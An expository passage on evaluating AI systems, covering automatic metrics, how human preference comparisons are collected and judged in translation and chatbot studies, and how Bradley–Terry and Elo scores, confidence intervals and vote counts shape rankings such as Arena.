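FID also measures variety, so a model can lose points for producing realistic images that are too similar. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it didn't explain the discrepancy for diffusion models. When they kept the distance formula but replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without category labels, the rankings matched people's judgments much more closely. This suggests that the problem was mainly in the measurements that went into the formula. But researchers have been slow to switch, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) still describes FID as the most popular metric of its kind.

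### Test sets built around what is easy to score

Metrics also affect which tasks researchers test. A task with a convenient scoring formula is more likely to end up in a public dataset, even if few people need an AI system to do it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) compared such datasets with what customers asked OpenAI's models to do. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of the requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. One of the paper's example requests is for a story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

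The researchers also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large compilations of public datasets, FLAN and T0. Judges compared these models' answers to customers' requests with answers from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. They preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time against the FLAN version and 79% against the T0 version. The choice of tasks may not be the only reason for this preference. Ouyang and colleagues also thought that the inputs in the public datasets had too little variety, and InstructGPT had the advantage of being trained on preferences similar to the judges'. The usage figures are also old and come from early customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list.

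The old metrics stay in use partly out of habit. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated systems for generating text. Automatic metrics appeared in 98 of them and human evaluations in 59. BLEU and ROUGE were the most popular metrics, despite years of criticism. For 77% of the metrics recorded, the paper gave no reason for the choice, and only a small minority of papers compared their automatic scores with human judgments. Metrics are also convenient, since a program can rescore thousands of outputs after every small change to a system.

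### Where automatic scores work

Most of these problems disappear when a program can check the answer, as it can for a maths problem. The program marks an answer wrong even if it differs from the correct one by a single digit. Tests can check code in a similar way. Many different programs can be correct, and a good set of tests can accept all of them, which a word count can't. But the tests may still miss a fault that nobody thought to test for.

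Translation is more open-ended than a maths problem but less so than a story, because a sentence can have many good translations but they all have to keep its meaning. The leading metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) tested several metrics on translations between Spanish and Esperanto. MetricX and COMET matched human judgments best, even though the ratings they were trained on did not include Esperanto. BLEU was close to random for translations into Esperanto and moderately accurate for translations into Spanish.

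Learned metrics are less dependable for languages and subjects that are far from their training data. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used a mix of learned metrics and automated judges for its preliminary ranking in 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that the scores barely agreed for some languages. The correlation between xCOMET, a learned metric, and a judge based on GPT-4.1 was 0.45 for translations from English into Bengali, but about zero for Bhojpuri. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers instead used chrF++, an older metric that counts matching letters and words. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites the findings of that year's WMT task on evaluation, which are subtitled "Linguistic diversity is challenging and references still help".

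Two smaller studies also support this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), people rated the best of three systems for Fongbe, a West African language, about twice as highly as the other two. BERTScore, which compares a neural network's representations of words, gave all three nearly the same score, whereas BLEU and chrF++ both scored the best one highest. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert assessments of 60 translations from the ancient Greek physician Galen. COMET and BLEURT were both trained on human ratings, but COMET had a correlation of 0.60 with the experts and BLEURT only 0.32. With so few translations, the differences between individual metrics are uncertain.

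Human preferences can also improve tests that have fixed answers. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and its overall score usually gives every question the same weight. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, asked whether different weights would make the score a better guide to which models people prefer. They had results from more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions. A model's score s is the weighted sum of its results, and for every pair in which model i ranks above model j in the preference ranking, their method adjusts the weights to reduce

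log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This penalty is large when the less preferred model scores higher, and close to zero when the preferred model scores much higher. A question therefore gains weight if the preferred models tend to get it right and the less preferred ones don't.

The researchers fitted the weights on models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and tested them on larger ones. With equal weights, the benchmark put 54% of pairs in the right order for helpfulness, hardly better than chance. With the fitted weights, it got 78% right. Using only the task that best matched the preferences gave 68%, so some of the gain came from ignoring irrelevant tests. The result also depended on whose preferences the researchers tried to predict. With a different measure of helpfulness, fitting the weights raised the accuracy from 48% to 62%, no better than the best single task.

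Gutierrez and colleagues used reward models to simulate the preferences in this experiment instead of having people rank the models, and reward models may miss much of the variety in what people want. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. As few as 20 models would have been enough in some cases, but the researchers could identify the right 20 only by trying many groups and checking the results. A more basic problem, which they acknowledge, is that the weights are only as good as the preference ranking used to fit them, and someone who already has a reliable ranking may not need the benchmark.

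## How comparisons are collected

A preference ranking depends on how researchers collect the comparisons. What they show judges and how they word the question can change which system wins.

### One comparison, step by step

To compare two models, a team first needs prompts, such as a request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. If the team invents all the prompts, it tests only what it happened to think of. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, they took most of their prompts from customers, with a limit of 200 per customer so that a few heavy users couldn't dominate. They also excluded customers whose prompts they had used in training, so that InstructGPT wouldn't benefit from having been trained on the same people's requests. But customers had written the test prompts for an early version of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers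 therefore ran a second test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and got much the same result.

The judges hadn't written the prompts, so they had to work out what each customer wanted. They were instructed to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, so that a guess about the task wouldn't be recorded as a preference between answers.

Next, each model produces answers. The team should sample these answers at random, because a comparison of hand-picked answers would partly measure the team's choices. How a model produces its outputs can also change the result. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) had people compare whole conversations by different chatbots. Some were conversations with people, and others were cheaper ones in which a chatbot talked to itself. A Hugging Face chatbot won 55% of comparisons with a simple baseline when judges read its conversations with people,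 but only 26% when they read its conversations with itself, which quickly broke down.

The team must also decide how much of each output to show judges. Christiano and colleagues found that judges needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, while a single frame gave so little information that training would have needed many more comparisons. They chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew roughly in line with length. These clips may still have been too short for the game Q*bert, where they could be confusing and the system trained on human choices never completed the first level.

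Judges can also compare more than two outputs at a time. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to rank four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs for one reading of the prompt. These pairs are closely related, and the reward model overfit the training data when the researchers treated them as separate examples. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. Best–worst scaling is a quicker variant in which a judge picks only the best and worst of several items, often four. With four items, these two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs.

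Judges shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, because a model's reputation could influence them. When judges compare conversations, they might also blame a chatbot for a dull human partner, so Li and colleagues showed the partner's lines in grey and asked judges to ignore that text.

The two systems' answers should appear on random sides of the screen. If judges who see no difference choose the left answer 55% of the time, a system that always appears on the left wins 55% of those comparisons when it should win half. With random placement, judges may still favor the left, but this helps both systems equally. Li and colleagues checked their procedure by putting the same chatbot on both sides, and the results were close to 50–50.

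### The question and the answer

To find good wording, Li and colleagues tried 13 questions on judges who compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of judges gave the more common answer. When they mentioned both "interesting" and "boring" and asked who was more interesting, 86.7% did. But each question went to only about 20 judges, so the gap amounts to three or four people, and the judges all saw the same pair of conversations. The researchers also point out that judges can agree on an answer without understanding the question as intended.

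Researchers can define "better" in the instructions they give judges. Christiano and colleagues told their judges to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it. Judges were not to credit a player for having more lives left, because it had earned them before the clip began. For the four-legged robot Ant, judges had to put standing upright ahead of speed. The robot trained on their choices did better than one trained on error-free choices derived from the task's own scoring formula, apparently because the instruction about standing helped so much.

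The same judge might choose differently under different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told judges to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a customer asks for something dangerous, the two instructions could lead a judge to choose opposite answers.

The order in which judges read the texts can also matter. Stiennon and colleagues had judges write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post. Someone who reads the post first may not notice that a summary is ambiguous, because they already know what it is supposed to mean.

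Studies differ in which answers they let judges give. Christiano and colleagues let judges choose either clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie taught the reward model that the two clips were about equally good. They discarded "can't tell" answers, given for instance when a pendulum had moved off the screen, because treating these as ties would have taught the model that the clips were equally good when no judge had said so. Li and colleagues allowed neither "tie" nor "can't tell", so a judge who saw no difference had to guess.

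Stiennon and colleagues had judges rate on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. They expected that removing low-confidence choices would improve the training data, but doing so generally made the reward model less accurate. Those choices were less useful than confident ones but still helped.

It also helps to record who made each choice. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between references and summaries from the same baseline model. Judges preferred the references at a roughly constant rate, so there was no sign that their standards were drifting. Li and colleagues limited how many pairs each person could judge, and began with a test comparison between a weak chatbot and a human. They removed the answers of anyone who preferred the chatbot. This catches people who click at random, but it would also exclude anyone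 who sincerely preferred the chatbot.

### Choosing or scoring

A judge could score each output instead of choosing between two. Christiano and colleagues decided against this because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and new behaviours such as the backflip. They give no figures, so this is their experience rather than a measured result.

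The researchers did test whether comparisons work better than exact scores, using a program in place of the judges. The program used each task's formula either to pick which of two clips had earned more points or to give the exact number of points for each clip. The exact numbers contain more information, but comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks. The researchers attribute this to the size of the rewards, which varied a lot and made the numbers hard for the reward model to predict. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than whether it was positive or negative, neither method was consistently better.

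This experiment shows that comparisons can be easier for a neural network to learn from. It couldn't test whether they are easier for people to give, because the program never made a mistake and never became stricter or more lenient.

Li and colleagues compared pairwise choices with scores that people had given, mostly on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5 after talking to a chatbot. They mainly measured how often each method found a statistically significant difference between two chatbots, or between a chatbot and a person. For conversations about Wikipedia topics, choices found a significant difference in 8 of 10 pairs, and scores did in 6.

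The results were less clear for a second set of chatbots, which made small talk. Scores for how engaging they were had separated 5 of 9 pairs. Choices separated all 9 when judges read conversations in which each chatbot talked to itself, but only 3 when they read its conversations with people. The higher count for the self-chats may be partly due to the different material the judges read. The scores also came from earlier papers, and were given by people who had taken part in the conversations, while the judges only read them.

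### Why translation researchers stopped ranking

The strongest case against simple choices comes from translation, where researchers used them for years and then gave them up. In 2006, judges at the WMT conference scored each translation out of five for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the meaning it kept. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that ranking was the official method from 2008 to 2016. Judges put several translations of a sentence in order. In 2017, WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment, a score from 0 to 100 that focused on adequacy.

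Freitag and colleagues cite two findings behind the change from ranking to scoring. One study claimed that judges were more consistent with a continuous scale than with a five-point one. Another found that fluency and adequacy scores were closely related, which suggested that one score would be enough. Neither finding shows that scoring is better than ranking.

Ranking had practical drawbacks. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive ESA* that showing every system's output at once is difficult when judges have to read whole documents. If judges see only some of the systems, a system compared with strong rivals will look worse than it is unless a statistical model corrects for this. An average rank also doesn't show whether the winning translation is good enough for a customer to use.

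But the scores had their own problem, which became more serious as translations improved. Freitag and colleagues re-evaluated translations from WMT's 2020 competition. The organisers had used crowd workers to judge Chinese to English, and a mix of researchers and translators to judge English to German. The new judges were professional translators who could see the whole document. They marked each error and its type using a system called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A major error usually adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and lower is better. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a passage too garbled to mark scores 25.

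The professionals' rankings differed widely from the competition's. For English to German, the competition's judges had ranked one human translation last out of ten, below every machine. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, behind only the two other human translations, with 1.41 error points per passage against 2.02 for the best machine. For Chinese to English, the two groups' rankings were negatively correlated.

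The professionals in this comparison had different instructions as well as more expertise, and the crowd workers for Chinese to English had compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source. Freitag and colleagues therefore had crowd workers and professionals score the same translations on the same scale of 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked both at the top. The professionals' simple scores also ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the detailed error marking, so having expert judges seems to have mattered more for ranking systems than having them mark errors.

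None of these judges chose between two translations, so the study is evidence against using inexperienced judges but doesn't show that choosing is worse than scoring. Crowd workers who chose between translations could well have made the same mistakes. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers in the study favoured literal translations, which are easier to check.

Later work also suggests that the choice of judges affects how many errors are marked. WMT now uses a simpler method called Error Span Annotation, in which judges mark errors as major or minor without naming their type, then give a score from 0 to 100. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) repeated part of WMT's 2024 English-to-Russian evaluation with almost the same method but stricter requirements for judges. WMT's judges had typically spent 34 seconds on each passage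 and marked an average of 0.65 errors. The new judges spent about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Professional translators, using a more detailed method, took over six minutes and marked 4.66.

The extra effort made it easier to tell the systems apart. On the same passages, scores from WMT's judges separated seven systems and a human translation into two groups, while scores from the new judges separated them into six. The new judges marked more errors, but some of those may not be real. They also had extra examples to guide them and had to meet stricter entry requirements. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, a Russian technology company whose own system finished around the middle of the test.

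### Side by side again

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing between two translations with marking their errors. Professional translators worked in three ways: they marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and said which of two translations was better or that they were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

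| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Judges agreed hardly more when choosing between two translations than when marking errors in single translations. The clearest gain in agreement came from marking errors side by side in German. Seeing both translations also made judges treat them more equally. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, judges marked it in both 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time, and 68% of the time when they saw the two together. The one-at-a-time judgments were made a year earlier, so some of the improvement may be due to the judges' added experience.

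Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between two translations also cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. All three methods ranked the Chinese-to-English systems in the same order within each pair. For German, choosing reversed the order of one pair of similar systems. Judges had called 37% of those comparisons a tie, and the difference between the systems was small enough to be due to chance.

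Zouhar and colleagues kept the error marking and the scores but showed judges up to four translations at once. With three on the screen instead of one, the time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between two judges' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Judges also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by reading less thoroughly. A strong translation on the same screen lowered the scores of the others by about half a point, much less than the typical difference between systems.

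WMT has since adopted this method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professionals evaluated translations one at a time that year, using the full MQM system for two language pairs. For 2026, WMT switched to showing judges several translations together. They can compare outputs again, but they still have to mark the errors and score each translation separately.

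Marking errors suits translation because the source text determines what the output should mean, so a judge can point to a mistake. It would be less useful for a story, which could be free of errors and still be dull. A judge would have to give an overall preference instead.

### What agreement rates mean

Researchers often report an agreement rate to show that their judges are reliable. Four figures from OpenAI's work are typical.

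| Who agreed | Agreement rate | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Hired judges with researchers | 77% (± 2) | Summaries by one small model |
| Researchers with each other | 73% (± 4) | Summaries by the same model |
| InstructGPT's training judges with each other | 72.6% (± 1.5) | Answers to prompts |
| Separate judges with each other | 77.3% (± 1.3) | Answers to prompts |

The first two are from Stiennon and colleagues, and the others are from Ouyang and colleagues. Two people who chose at random would agree half the time, so 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

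In the summary project, hired judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. That seems to be more often than the researchers agreed with each other, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers had also trained the judges to choose as they would, and had dismissed the weakest performers. The 77% therefore mainly shows that the training worked. It doesn't measure how often untrained people would share the researchers' preferences.

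The InstructGPT figures are more surprising because the separate judges agreed with each other more than the training judges did, even though only the training judges had passed a screening test, which partly measured how well they identified harmful answers. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why. The separate judges may have relied on more obvious differences between answers or may have had easier pairs, so their higher agreement doesn't prove that their judgment was better.

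Agreement depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are. Stiennon and colleagues' hired judges agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time at worst, when the least proficient judges compared two summaries from the same well-trained model. The best judges reached about 85% on the easiest pairs. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but their opinions were no longer independent after the discussion. These rates exclude comparisons where either person had no preference.

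A simple model shows what an agreement rate can reveal about accuracy. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and each judge finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

The formula gives an agreement rate of 73% whether each judge is right about 84% of the time or only 16% of the time, because people who are usually wrong also agree with each other. In practice, judges may be right about some kinds of output and share a mistake about others, or there may be no correct answer because judges want different things.

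Collecting several judgments per pair reduces the effect of mistakes that judges make independently. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three judges agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single judge and close to the 78% that the simple model predicts. They still usually collected one judgment per pair, because they preferred to spend the judges' time on more pairs.

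A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their judges because of an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, where judges tended to prefer text copied from the original. Those judges rated the resulting model's summaries as high-quality, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor.

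## How votes become scores

If judges compare only two systems, the win rate is enough to show which one they prefer. With hundreds of systems, each system's win rate also depends on which opponents it faced. Most rankings of AI models correct for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley used for taste tests.

### From win rates to scores

Suppose every system has a strength, which is a positive number: a for system A and b for system B. The model assumes that the odds of A beating B are a to b, so A's chance of winning is a/(a + b), or 1/(1 + b/a). A system's score, s, is the natural logarithm of its strength. This turns the ratio of two strengths into a difference between two scores:

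P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so a computer searches for the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons and P is A's chance of winning, the logarithm of the votes' probability (the log-likelihood) is

60 · ln P + 40 · ln(1 − P)

Suppose system A wins 60 of 100 votes against system B, and P is the probability that A wins any one vote. The log-likelihood of this result is 60 ln P + 40 ln(1 − P), which is −69.3 if P is 50%, −67.3 if P is 60% and −69.6 if P is 70%. It is highest at exactly 60%, so the two scores differ by ln(60/40), or 0.405. With more systems, the computer adds up the same expression for every pair and adjusts all the scores together to make the total as high as possible.

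The votes determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit the 60–40 result as well as 100.405 and 100, because the formula subtracts one score from the other. Someone therefore has to choose a fixed point for the scale. The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, originally Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website where visitors ask a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site fixed its scale by giving one model, Mixtral-8x7B, a score of 1,114.

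The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B 60–40 and B beats a third system, C, 60–40. A's score is then 0.405 above B's and B's is the same distance above C's, which puts A 0.811 above C. A's odds of beating C are 1.5 times 1.5, or 2.25, which is a 69% chance. Thurstone's version, which uses a normal curve, predicts almost the same figure. The prediction could be wrong if C is good at whatever A does badly.

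As with Thurstone's scale, a system that wins every comparison has no definite score, because a higher score always fits the votes slightly better. A common solution is to subtract a small penalty for extreme scores from the log-likelihood. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores, which has little effect when there are many votes but keeps every score finite.

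### The Elo scale

Scores such as 0.405 are awkward to read, so rankings usually convert them to the scale that Elo made familiar in chess:

Elo score = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) · s

The 1500 is arbitrary. The other number, about 174, makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of 10 to 1.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.3% |
| 15 | 1.09 to 1 | 52.2% |
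| 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 141 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

In the example, A is about 70 points ahead of B and 141 ahead of C. Most leads that make news are much smaller. A model 15 points ahead of its rival would be expected to win about 52 comparisons in 100, an advantage few users would notice.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so researchers have to decide how to handle them. Suppose 45 of 100 judges prefer A, 30 prefer B and 25 call it a tie. If each tie counts as half a win for both systems, A's win rate is 57.5% and its lead is about 53 points. If the researchers drop the ties, the same votes give A 45 wins in 75 comparisons, or 60%, and a lead of 70 points.

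Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, and so does *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which tests how well text-only models come up with visual ideas, fits its scores only to comparisons with a winner and reports ties separately.

Arena has published its ranking both with and without ties. In mid-November 2026, its top ten models scored between 1497 and 1526 with ties included, a range of 29 points, and between 1514 and 1550 without them, a range of 36. About 23% of the leading model's votes were ties. The top eight places looked much the same in both rankings.

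A third option is to add ties to the model itself. *EmoPrefer* (2025), a study of whether models can predict people's preferences about descriptions of emotion, uses

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + β)  and  P(tie) = β / (a + b + β)

where a and b are the strengths again and a larger β makes ties more likely. This has an odd side effect. Two strong systems tie less often than two weak ones, even if both pairs are evenly matched, because β is a smaller part of the total. The Davidson model avoids this by making the tie term proportional to √(ab). *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calculates rankings both with the Davidson model and by splitting ties.

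### Updating after each vote or fitting all the votes at once

Although AI rankings use Elo's scale, most of them don't use his method of calculation. In chess, each game adjusts the ratings that the players had before it:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far a single comparison can move a rating. Suppose two AI models both start at 1500 and K is 32. A wins the first comparison, so A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. When B wins the second, A loses about 17.5 points, more than the 16 it gained, because it was now the favourite. Each model has won once, but B finishes about 3 points ahead because its win came later.

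Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that online scores, which change after each result, adapt to new conditions but never converge. Scores fitted to all the votes at once converge to the true values if those values are fixed.

A released AI model usually stays the same, so a vote from March is as informative as one from June. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, switched from online Elo to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, when it had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that this made the ratings significantly more stable. In the same update, LMSYS began to distinguish between versions of the same model, such as the March and June releases of GPT-4. The distinction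 matters more under Bradley–Terry, because a single score for a model that had changed would average its old and new behaviour.

### How certain a score is

A different set of voters would have given slightly different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how large this variation is. If researchers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give.

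The bootstrap is one way to calculate an interval. A computer draws votes at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then fits the scores again, repeats the process many times and measures how much the scores vary. *SciArena* uses 100 repetitions. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* draws whole tasks instead of single votes, to keep comparisons about the same task together. Arena, formerly LMArena, has replaced the bootstrap with a much faster formula that gives the interval directly.

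In the earlier example, with 100 votes, the interval around A's 70-point lead over B runs from about 1 to 140 points. A's predicted win rate against C is even less certain because it combines the errors from two comparisons. The true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 80%.

The interval around a score narrows roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the week to 22 November, with a score of 1527 ± 10 from 4,262 votes. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1503 ± 3 from 84,188 votes.

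Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold given every model's score interval. To find the best rank, Arena counts the models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest, then adds one. For the worst rank, it compares the other models' highest plausible scores with this model's lowest. In mid-November, the leading model scored 1526 ± 10 and had a rank spread of first to third.

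This method is cautious, because it can count two models as tied even when the data can separate them. The third model scored 1511 ± 6. Its interval overlapped the leader's by one point, so Arena's rule counts them as tied. But for the two models to be level, the leader's score would have to be too high and the third model's too low. If the errors are independent, the 15-point difference between them has an interval of about ± 12 points, which excludes zero.

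### How many judgments are enough

Before collecting votes, researchers can estimate how many they will need. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the formula

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where n is the number of votes with a winner and δ is the true preference margin (0.1 for a win rate of 60%). With that many votes, a study has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

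The number 2.63 comes from two requirements. The win rate from n votes has a standard error of about 1/(2√n) when the systems are close. To count as significant, the observed margin has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. But chance makes the observed margin smaller than the true one half the time, so the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger for the study to succeed 90% of the time. Together these make 3.24 standard errors:

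δ = 3.24 / (2√n),  so  n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of votes needed. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 60% requires 263 votes. With only 100, as in the example, researchers would miss the difference about half the time.

Lee suggests running a small pilot study and putting its result into the formula. In his example, a pilot of 50 votes has a win rate of 56%, which implies that the full study needs about 731 votes. That figure is less precise than it looks, because a win rate from 50 votes could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points. The pilot is useful for detecting large differences, but not for distinguishing a small difference from none.

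Lee then found margins of 0.10 or less in six (17.6%) of the 34 model pairs on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. The typical margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect. Six pairs is a small sample, and most of the 34 were easy to separate, with a median margin of 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. Lee thinks this is partly because pairs with a clear difference tended to attract more votes. Small margins were about as common for images (14%) and much more common for code (41%).

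If a study finds no significant difference, the systems may be equally good, or the study may have been too small. Lee argues that researchers often draw the first conclusion when they should draw the second.

### Can researchers make do with fewer votes?

Lee shows that collecting votes only on the prompts that best separate two systems rarely saves money when the difference between the systems is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt. If system A is slightly better at everything, a vote on a poem is as informative as a vote on a recipe, so moving votes from one to the other gains nothing. In this situation, no method of allocating votes does substantially better in the worst case than collecting them in proportion to how common each kind of prompt is.

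Researchers need fewer votes if the difference is concentrated in one type of prompt. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons on coding, which makes up a tenth of the prompts, and half of the rest. Its overall win rate is 51%, which takes about 26,300 votes to detect, but 263 votes on coding alone would be enough to detect its advantage there. Lee describes a two-stage method for such cases, which collects a few votes on every type of prompt and then the rest on the most promising types. Researchers have to find those types first, though, and they end up with evidence that A is better at coding, not that users would notice much difference overall. Lee found that in most real comparisons, the difference was spread thinly across prompts.

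He also argues that a carefully chosen set of questions makes systems easier to separate. MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in areas such as maths, reasoning and writing, partly supports this, because its results varied less from prompt to prompt than Chatbot Arena's. But the median margin Lee reports was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Chatbot Arena (0.321), and so were the smallest margins. The two sets of pairs differ, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

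Lee's formula also assumes that votes are independent, which they may not be if one enthusiastic person votes hundreds of times. If every vote had a correlation of just 0.001 with every other, a million votes would provide no more information than 1,000 independent ones, which is too few for a margin of 0.05, since that requires 1,051. Lee calls this a deliberately pessimistic case. He found that correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference, because visitors rarely submit the same prompt twice, but that check doesn't cover repeated votes by the same person.

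### Reading a published ranking

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a score of 1527, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, and two models tied at 1512. The tenth-ranked model scored 1501.

The leader's 15-point advantage over the pair tied at 1512 corresponds to an expected win rate of 52.2% against either of them. A direct comparison would need about 5,650 decisive votes to detect this advantage reliably, according to Lee's formula. The 7-point gap between first and second corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, and detecting it would need about 26,000 decisive votes.

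The top of the table was even closer in early September. IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505. A 2-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3%, and detecting it would take more than 300,000 decisive votes between those two models. Their combined total against all opponents was about 99,000 votes, including ties. Only 15 points separated first place from tenth.

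These figures are for planning, and a smaller study can still reach significance if chance exaggerates the difference. The formula also ignores ties, which Arena's main ranking counts as half-wins. In the mid-November ranking that excluded ties, the first and third models were 17 points apart instead of 15, which lowers the requirement to about 4,400 decisive votes.

Votes can show which of A and B is better even if judges compare each only with C. This takes more votes than comparing A with B directly, about four times as many in total when all three are close in quality.

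### When two votes change the leader

Huang and colleagues tested rankings by looking for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the order. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and fitted the scores again to check that the order had changed. This last step ensures that any change the method finds is real, but the method can still miss a fragile ranking.

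In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to change the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

Both of the decisive votes were upsets, in which the second-placed version of GPT-4 lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Upsets move scores unusually far because the scoring model gives them such a low probability. A language model should lose to an equal opponent half the time, but to one rated 400 points lower only 9% of the time. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 examine the two votes, it labeled both untypical of what users would prefer.

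| Votes or results | Removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Tennis (ATP) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Two votes among thousands can move a score by only a fraction of a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been practically level. The result is less alarming for readers who treat the two as tied for first than for those who see first place as an achievement in itself. Basketball rankings are also fragile. Confidence intervals don't entirely remove the problem. Huang and colleagues found cases where a model was alone in first place even after allowing for its interval, but shared first place once they removed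 a small fraction of the votes.

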